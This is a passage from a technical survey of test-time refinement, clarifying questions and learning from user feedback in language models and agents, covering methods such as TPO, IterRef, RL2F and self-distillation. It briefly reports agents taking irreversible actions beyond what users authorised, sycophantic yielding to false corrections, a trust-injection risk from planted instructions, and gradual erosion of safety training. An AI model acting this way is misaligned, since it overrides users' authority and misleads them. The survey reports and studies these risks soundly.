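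Some of this gain probably comes from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate more than doubled, but the length-adjusted win rate rose by only about five points. The Arena-Hard figures aren't adjusted for length. Length can't easily explain the gain on MATH-500, where each problem has a definite right answer.

Li and colleagues also compared TPO, which generated 15 answers per prompt, with best-of-N on 100 prompts from each of three test sets. GPT-4, as the judge, chose TPO's answer over the best-of-30 answer in 65.2% of cases and over the best-of-60 answer in 57.5%. With 300 comparisons, chance could shift these figures by five or six points, so the lead over best-of-60 is fairly small.

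Adding rounds also used samples more efficiently than adding samples to each round. Four rounds of five samples reached about the same reward as two rounds of 15, using 25 answers instead of 45, including the initial answers.

TPO failed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the reward for its answers fell from round to round. Li and colleagues conclude that the policy must follow instructions well enough to interpret and apply the critiques. They didn't train any model to do this, and think such training might help small models.

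In *Textual Self-Attention Network*, Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains on a different version of Arena-Hard. With a compressed version of the same 70B model, TPO raised the score only from 5.5 to 6.0, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 22% to 32%. With gpt-oss-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI, TPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 72.5 to 75.2, but MATH-500 accuracy fell by a point.

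Mo and colleagues' own method has the policy compare the four highest-scoring answers and combine their strengths in a new one. It raised gpt-oss-20B's Arena-Hard score to 82.8 and also improved the 8B model's reward. The researchers think weaker models can use several concrete answers more easily than an abstract critique. They tested TPO as a rival to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

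### Shared reward models and uncounted tokens

TPO's gains on two of its tests, HH-RLHF and the safety test BeaverTails, aren't just a result of using the same reward model to guide the loop and score the answers. The score on both tests is the average from a reward model called FsfairX, which also guided the loop in most of the experiments. When the other reward model guided the loop, the FsfairX scores were even higher, at 0.1 instead of −0.6 on HH-RLHF and −4.1 instead of −4.8 on BeaverTails. The two reward models may still share some biases, such as a preference for long answers.

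The comparison with best-of-N counts only answers, which understates how much text TPO generates. Two rounds of TPO also produce two critiques and two sets of instructions. In the desert example, one critique and one set of instructions together were much longer than the first answer, and the revised answer was longer too. If that example were typical, TPO would generate as much text as about 25 answers of the original length, which is close to best-of-30 but far below best-of-60. The policy also has to read the earlier answers and critiques, which adds input tokens.

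Yang and colleagues point out that few comparisons of parallel and sequential methods count the computation used to select or verify answers in the same total as the computation used to generate them. TPO uses much less computation per prompt than preference training uses in total, but it needs that computation for every prompt.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared the two approaches by total tokens on competitive programming problems. In the sequential version, the model checked each attempt and used the result to rewrite it. This scored higher than independent attempts at every budget tested, with about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. Independent attempts finished sooner because they could run in parallel. Combining the two approaches worked best.

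### Why earlier answers can improve later ones

In best-of-N, finding a good answer doesn't improve the next one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why showing the policy its good answers can help.

They assume that the training data came from several kinds of writer, each with their own way of answering, and that answers appearing together came from the same kind. A policy that has learned this perfectly will treat earlier answers in its context as clues to which kind of writer it should imitate. If $h$ is the list of earlier answers and $\pi_j$ describes writers of kind $j$, then

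$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h) = \sum_j P(j \mid h)\, \pi_j(y \mid x)$$

Suppose 10% of the data came from careful writers, who produce a high-scoring answer 20% of the time. The rest came from careless writers, who do so 1% of the time. Given only the prompt, the policy's chance of producing a high-scoring answer is $0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 2.9\%$.

Suppose the system puts one high-scoring answer in the context. If careful writers are 20 times as likely as other writers to produce such an answer, the policy's weight on careful writers rises from 10% to 69%, and the chance that its next answer also scores high rises to 14.1%. With two high-scoring answers in the context, that chance is 19.6%. It can't exceed 20%, because the policy can't do better than the best kind of writer in its data.

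In reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, the policy writes one answer at a time, and the system adds an answer to the context only if its reward model score reaches a threshold. After $n$ answers, the system returns the one with the highest score.

Let $n_{\text{par}}$ be the number of samples that parallel sampling needs, $n_{\text{best}}$ the number needed when sampling only from the best kind of writer, and $n_{\text{hist}}$ the number needed to collect enough high-scoring answers for the context. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a version that waits for enough high-scoring answers before using them needs about

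$$n_{\text{best}} + \sqrt{n_{\text{hist}}\,(n_{\text{par}} - n_{\text{best}})}$$

samples when $n_{\text{par}}$ is larger than $n_{\text{hist}}$. For example, if parallel sampling needs 10,000 samples and the other two numbers are 100, the sequential method needs about 1,100. On easier prompts, where $n_{\text{par}}$ is below $n_{\text{hist}}$, it has no advantage.

The proof also assumes that every answer above the threshold is clearly more likely to come from the best kind of writer than from any other. If this is false, the context can push the policy in the wrong direction, and each new answer may strengthen the error. The proof measures quality with the same reward that selects the answers, so it doesn't cover errors in the reward model. It also applies only to earlier answers placed in the context, not to written critiques like TPO's.

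Yu and colleagues tested the method with two small Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics and science problems. It generally did better than best-of-N, although best-of-N matched it on three sets when there were many samples. Keeping all earlier answers, good or bad, in the context did slightly worse than best-of-N on the easier problems of MATH-500 but better on the hardest.

Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.97 worked about equally well, but at 0.90 too many poor answers entered the context, and at 0.99 there were too few answers to learn from. Keeping the three best answers regardless of their absolute scores also worked less well, especially with few samples, because on a hard problem all three may be wrong. TPO has the same weakness because it always builds on the best answer in its cache.

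Changing the context can also make answers more varied. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) studied machine translation with very little randomness in token selection. Independent samples then become nearly identical, so best-of-N has almost nothing to choose from. Sequential samples still differed usefully, because the policy saw different earlier translations each time. Showing it fewer earlier translations improved the results and required less computation.

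### Revising unfinished text in diffusion models

A policy that writes from left to right can't change an earlier token without rewriting what follows. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, using the text on both sides. In the usual version, however, a token stays fixed once it is filled in.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, remove this restriction with a method called IterRef. At chosen steps, the system blanks out randomly selected tokens anywhere in the unfinished text $z$, and the model fills them in again to produce a candidate $z'$. The system accepts the candidate with probability

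$$\min\big(1,\ \exp\big((r(z') - r(z))/\alpha\big)\big)$$

where $r$ estimates how well the finished text will score. A better candidate always replaces the old text. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.1 lower has a 37% chance of acceptance, which helps the search leave a version that is good but not the best. With endless repetition, the probability of each text becomes proportional to its original probability times $\exp(r/\alpha)$. This has the same form as the ideal RLHF policy, but no training is involved.

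The researchers split a fixed total of 32 candidates across rounds of re-blanking. They used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, and steered it towards toxic text, correct grammar or a chosen sentiment.

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Grammar | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 85.3 | 74.0 | 54.0 |
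| 16 | 2 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 48.0 |
| 32 | 1 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 34.3 |

IterRef worked far better with several rounds than with one. The published formula picks one of each round's candidates at random before the acceptance test, so extra candidates contribute less than they would in best-of-N. With equal computation, IterRef usually beat best-of-N. The exception was grammar with LLaDA-8B, probably because the model's text was already well formed.

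The best time to revise depended on the goal. With a smaller diffusion model, revising only near the end gave the best grammar score, but revising throughout made toxicity and sentiment easier to steer.

In a safety test of IterRef, the researchers reversed the toxicity reward to favor nontoxic text and had LLaDA-8B continue 15 highly toxic prompts, 20 times each. With about four times the usual computation, fewer than 10% of the continuations counted as toxic. IterRef often avoided toxicity by completing the sentence as if quoting someone else.

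## Human feedback while the model is working

A reward model can rank answers, but it has no information about what a particular user meant. Suppose a user asks an agent for a quarterly report, and the agent takes 30 actions to build a table of calendar quarters when the user wanted fiscal quarters. The agent could have prevented this by asking at the start, and a remark from the user halfway through would have reduced the wasted work.

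Users can't follow an agent as closely as a COACH trainer could follow a robot, so they have to focus on a few points in its work. Developers have to decide when the agent asks for feedback, what kind of reply it accepts, whether it waits for one, and what happens to the work already done.

### Approvals and interruptions

A coding agent proposes a command or an edit, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before proposing the next step. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes the approval modes of tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In the strictest mode, the agent waits for the user to confirm each action. Other modes approve low-risk edits automatically or let the agent run entirely on its own. Unlike later correction, approval can stop an irreversible action before it happens. Agents from several companies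 have already taken irreversible actions on live systems that went beyond what users had authorised.

Users tend to give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%, according to a summary of Anthropic's research posted on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* page. *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it, so the feedback it gets depends a lot on how well it asks.

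### When to ask a question

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task by removing necessary details, making requests ambiguous or adding contradictions. Agents couldn't fill these gaps by searching or guessing, but they could ask a simulated person, who gave the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps.

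The table shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts.

| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
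| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The test is harsh because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. But the models clearly had the skill to do the work and mostly failed to notice what they hadn't been told.

An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues combine recall $R$, the share of gaps it asks about, with precision $P$, the share of its questions that are relevant:

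$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%.

An agent can't settle everything by asking questions before it starts, because many gaps in a task become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, it found only 11% of the gaps. But an agent that waits to ask may build on a wrong assumption in the meantime.

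Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the cost of waiting. They removed information from tasks and supplied it after a fixed fraction $t$ of the expected number of actions. If $C(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information, and those actions can't be undone, the value $V$ of the answer should satisfy

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

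A wrong goal affects almost every action from the start, so correcting it should quickly become less useful as the agent works. A missing data source affects fewer actions, and the agent may find it by exploring. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

| Missing information | Given at the start | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Never given |
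|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with online tools | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Data source, short tasks with online tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repair | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Data source, software repair | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the short tasks, telling the agent its goal halfway through barely helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their software tasks, even information that arrived 90% of the way through helped considerably, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo other actions. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.

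When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often didn't guarantee success, since Claude solved 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 3%. Newer models may well be better at asking.

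### Interrupting a model

Users also think of things the agent never asked about. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a message arrives mid-reasoning. They recorded a model's full reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, cut it off between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. They mainly used open models because companies don't usually let outsiders intervene in a proprietary model's reasoning.

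When the message forced the model to answer at once, its accuracy was generally higher the longer it had already reasoned. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, the answer was sometimes ten times as long as usual because the model kept reasoning inside it, including in code comments on programming tasks. Interrupting the model early may therefore save the user very little time.

When asked to hurry on hard tasks, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

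Models had the most trouble with new information. Wu and colleagues changed a detail of each problem, such as a number, and sent the correct version while the model was working. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model had doubted the correction and kept solving the problem as first given, although GPT-OSS rarely did this.

It helped to add a sentence, in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced it on harder tasks. Software that adds such a sentence needs to verify who sent the update, since the sentence could also lead the model to trust an instruction planted by someone else.

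Continuing after an update usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of the reasoning used in an uninterrupted run, even when the update came near the end.

An agent's earlier work also includes the changes it has made outside its text. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents 60% of the way through each of 165 web tasks to add, revise or withdraw a requirement. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start from a place called Randyland. One run failed because the agent left the old starting point in the route planner and reported the times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route.

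Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of tasks when it received added requirements partway through, compared with 13% when it never received them. With the interruption, it took about one fewer action on average and wrote 8% more tokens, so it evidently reused much of its earlier work. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38% of tasks and wrote 44% more tokens. The baseline agents lacked necessary information, so these figures show the value of the update but not the effect of receiving it late.

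In another experiment, the user supplied the missing information in up to three messages. Opus went from 5% with no messages to 42% with all three. DeepSeek V3.1 reached 21% after two messages and gained nothing from the third.

### Yes or no, a correction or a comment

More detailed feedback takes people longer to give. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of this extra effort in a user study. Participants checked machine-written descriptions of up to 100 short video clips in 30 minutes. Half of the descriptions contained errors. Each participant used one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, correcting the wrong words, or writing freely.

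The analysis covered 136 people, with a median age of 20, who took part for extra course credit. Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking words. Correcting words and writing freely took the longest, with no significant difference between them overall. Everyone became faster with practice.

The researchers also scored how well the feedback dealt with each part of a description. Free text scored highest overall, partly because participants could earn extra credit for adding accurate details. But in the last quarter of the session, its quality fell below that of marking or correcting words. Participants were also writing faster by then, which suggests they were putting in less effort. Marking and correcting gave steadier results, probably because they direct attention to particular words.

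In a second experiment, Shahriari and colleagues trained two vision-language models, which take video as well as text, to judge whether a description was accurate.

| Feedback | Human effort | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | Lowest | 80% | 65% |
| Marking wrong words | Low | 80% | 57% |
| Correcting wrong words | High | 84% | 68% |
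| Free text | High | 90% | 75% |

The method that needed the fewest resources produced most of the improvement. But the test used only ten clips, and the prompts still included the user's feedback. With "the user answered no" in the prompt, a model hardly needed the video. The results therefore reflect how well the models used each kind of feedback as much as what they learned from it, and they may not apply to text-only models.

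The researchers also had Llama 3 turn the simpler feedback into full sentences. When the feedback was corrected words, this raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, more than free text achieved. When it was yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, because Llama 3 had to guess what was wrong. Asking people for short corrections and having a language model expand them into sentences may be a good compromise.

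### Feedback friction

Accurate feedback helps only if the model acts on it. In RefineBench's guided refinement, large models acted on feedback well when it listed exactly what the answer should contain. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback that explained an error but withheld the final answer. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one existed, then wrote advice. The model tried again with all its earlier attempts and the advice in its context, for up to ten attempts in total.

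Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated how many problems each model would have solved if it had used all the good advice it received. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below this estimate. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

Detailed advice still worked much better than only telling the model its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed advice and 46.7% without it. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. With four options, eliminating each rejected one would give the right answer by the fourth attempt.

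The model o4-mini classified the errors that remained on four of the tests after ten rounds with Claude 3.7. Depending on the test and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate advice. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback friction", but the term doesn't distinguish between ignoring advice and lacking the skill to follow it. On an unfamiliar form of multiplication, for example, no model scored above 20%.

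The friction wasn't explained by confidence in the first answer, familiarity with the topic, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that had already failed improved the results, but not enough to reach the target.

Later evidence shows that feedback helps models improve flawed answers, but is often not enough for a small model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how well models improve flawed answers with and without a user's comment on the problem. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, the comment raised a large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and a small model's from 26% to 53%, so the small model still failed on almost half the examples.

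### Lessons from a better-informed teacher

Models may use corrections poorly because most of their training rewards a single answer. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, treat the use of corrections as a skill to train. Their method, RL2F, turns an ordinary problem into a lesson:

1. The student model attempts the problem, and a program checks the answer.
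2. If the answer is right, the student receives a reward of 1 and the lesson ends.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model that has the solution or the test results gives a hint without revealing the answer.
4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its context. If it reaches the maximum number of turns without success, the reward is 0.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely.

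With $h_t$ for the conversation so far and $k$ for the teacher's private information, the student's message $y_t$ and the teacher's hint $f_t$ are

$$y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad f_t \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid h_t, y_t, k)$$

The teacher can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes entirely from $k$. Automatic checks detected the teacher giving away the solution in about 0.3% of cases.

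Before any such training, the researchers tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. All four models still failed many problems after several hints. GPT-5 generally gained more from the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems where the two started at almost the same level. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its wrong answer after a precise correction, then repeated it again after the next correction, this time without any reasoning.

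Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics lessons. When a teacher gave it hints, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers helped only slightly. In the example conversations, it worked through the hints and changed its approach. The table shows how far the training carried over to other subjects.

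| Test | Before training | Single-answer training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), with teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming), with teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles), with teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average of ten interactive tasks, no teacher | 48.8 | 48.3 | 53.5 |

The transfer is real but uneven. Linguini accounts for most of the gain with a teacher. Among the ten other tasks, a word-grouping puzzle, maze navigation and circuit decoding account for more than 80% of the total gain. The code-editing score fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

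The researchers also trained a student to predict the teacher's hints without seeing the solution. The student could then criticise its own answers, and it did better this way than when a teacher with the solution guided it. Ordinary self-refinement seldom helps this much, so practice in predicting informed criticism may make self-refinement more effective.

### Social meta-learning

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) use almost the same design in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* but look more closely at how the student behaves in conversation. All five researchers also worked on RL2F, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

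They trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, with eight conversations per problem. The reward $r_i$ of each conversation becomes an advantage by comparison with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight conversations succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, ignoring the discount for taking more turns. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Hints therefore allow training on problems the student couldn't solve in one attempt.

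The student trained on conversations of at most four turns, but in tests it continued to benefit from hints for up to ten turns. A model trained on single answers, with four times as many per problem, did equally well on the first attempt but fell behind as conversations went on. Imitating successful conversations also worked less well than reinforcement learning. A stronger teacher made little difference during training, though it gave more useful hints during tests. Training on mathematics helped the student use feedback on code, and vice versa.

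In another test, the user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece. Social meta-learning raised accuracy from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after single-answer training. The model trained with social meta-learning scored 94.1%, about 24 points higher, when the first message contained the full problem.

The training taught the model to use hints but didn't directly encourage it to ask for information. Cook and colleagues added a preliminary stage, Q-priming, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions. The chance of replacing a wrong answer was $0.75^t$ at turn $t$, so it fell from 75% on the first turn to 56% on the second. The model saw the solution when writing these questions. After both stages, it was over five times as likely to ask a clarifying question when it received a problem in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts. Trinh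 and colleagues instead directly rewarded a model with 32 billion weights for asking relevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

In both teacher–student designs, the teacher worked from correct solutions or real test results, so the student had little reason to learn when to reject a correction. But users are sometimes wrong, and Klissarov and colleagues say their training might encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. They didn't test for it. A useful test would mix true and false corrections and measure how often the model changes a correct answer.

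## Turning feedback received in use into memory or new weights

A correction outlasts the conversation only if the system saves it as text the model can read later or trains it into the weights.

A remark such as "too formal" doesn't contain the better answer needed for training. The model can often produce that answer itself if developers give it extra computation or information. They then train it to perform as well without that help.

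### Learning to do without the help

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied this idea to the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. Their "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move immediately. Their "expert" is a tree search, which simulates 10,000 continuations of the game before each move. One round has four steps:

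1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert searches for good moves in each position.
3. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, so the expert improves too.

A version that keeps all its earlier data would be DAgger if it left out the fourth step. In the experiments, a network playing without search won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. Against the original search, a search guided by such a network won 97% of its games, while the original search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

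The rules of Hex determine who won, but many tasks have no such check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for these tasks. The expert is a person working with several copies of the model. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines their answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

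The experiments used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a fixed program split up the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, instead of tens of millions of solved questions. The experiments did not show whether people can split up messier real questions.

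*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model's own revisions as training targets. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which also helped with harmful requests. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. The revised answer called breaking into the wifi an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

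The loop resembles Self-Refine up to this point. But Bai and colleagues then trained a model on the original requests and the revised answers, without the drafts and criticisms, so that it would give the better answer on the first try. They used 182,831 prompts with four revisions each, and drew one of 16 principles at random for each revision. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained the model on ordinary answers to another 135,296 prompts.

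The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score from a reward model but lowered the helpfulness score. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a criticism first. After training on the revisions, the model was less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on harmlessness. Reinforcement learning using a model's judgements of harm instead of people's then made it less harmful than both.

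### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

In Constitutional AI, the developers decide what the model should criticise. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, take the criticism from users' next messages. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it:

1. The model writes an answer $y$ to the conversation so far, $x$, and the user replies with a message $o$.
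2. The system adds the reply to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The model computes the probability of each token in its original answer, with and without the reply in the prompt. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the reply raised its probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

If token $y_i$ has probability $p_i$ without the reply and $q_i$ with it, its signal is the log-ratio

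$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The update has the same form as COACH's, with $A_i$ in place of the trainer's signal:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The table shows the calculation with made-up probabilities.

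| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

The comma is penalised most, because the model could have stopped there. After the comma, the rest of the sentence is likely with or without the complaint. Training lowers the comma's probability, which makes alternatives such as ending the answer more likely. It also slightly reinforces "YES", which a thumbs-down would have penalised along with everything else.

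In another example, the user wanted a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative values. When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, all the values were close to zero. An irrelevant reply therefore has little effect on the weights, even if nobody filters it out.

### Results from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 user replies to answers. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a set of ChatGPT logs selected for signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy.

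The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard prompts in Arena-Hard are mostly mathematics and coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
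| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B had both the largest gain and the only clear loss, on the hard prompts. Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Many of the Olmo gains are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers think the method works best when the model can already make good use of a user's reply.

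Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the models weren't simply copying GPT-4. The choice of conversations mattered somewhat. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points, and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly.

The researchers also adapted models to individual users simulated by other language models. One simulated user preferred short, casual summaries for beginners. The trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the change. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

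These users commented only on what was in their profiles, so real people would probably give a noisier signal. Personal preferences are also awkward to store in weights, because a developer has to either keep separate weights for each user or let one person's taste affect everyone's answers.

### Does this maximise the user's hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly maximises a reward that the user never states. They first assume that users tend to choose replies that are valuable to them:

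$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)$$

Here $p(o \mid x)$ is how common the reply $o$ is in general, and $r(x,y,o)$ is its value to the user after answer $y$. They also assume that the model updates on the reply by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $p(o \mid x, y)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Averaging the log-ratio for a whole answer over the user's possible replies then gives

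$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average value of answer $y$, and $Z(x,y)$ is the average of $\exp(r(x,y,o))$ over replies drawn from $p(o \mid x)$.

Raising the left side would raise the reward if $Z$ were the same for every answer, but $Z$ depends on the answer and can cancel the reward completely. For example, if one answer is worth 5 to the user and another is worth 1, whatever the user replies, then $\log Z$ is 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so both answers score zero.

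The Bayesian assumption also gives the wrong result in the water example. People are more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a full sentence than after a plain "YES", so by Bayes' rule the complaint would make the full sentence *more* probable. The real model makes it less probable because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance. The method seems to work because models follow instructions, which the derivation leaves out. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer the derivation only as intuition and rely on their experiments as evidence.

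A model that follows the user's reply may also follow a mistaken one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests how models react when a user answers a correct response with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Three of the instruction-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones. Qwen2.5 was better at keeping its most confident answers. If the rescored probabilities reflect this kind of compliance, self-distillation will train the user's mistake into the weights.

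Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the reply. Filtering out harmful messages may not be enough, since *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that even repeated training on harmless feedback can gradually weaken a model's safety training.

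### What self-distillation can damage

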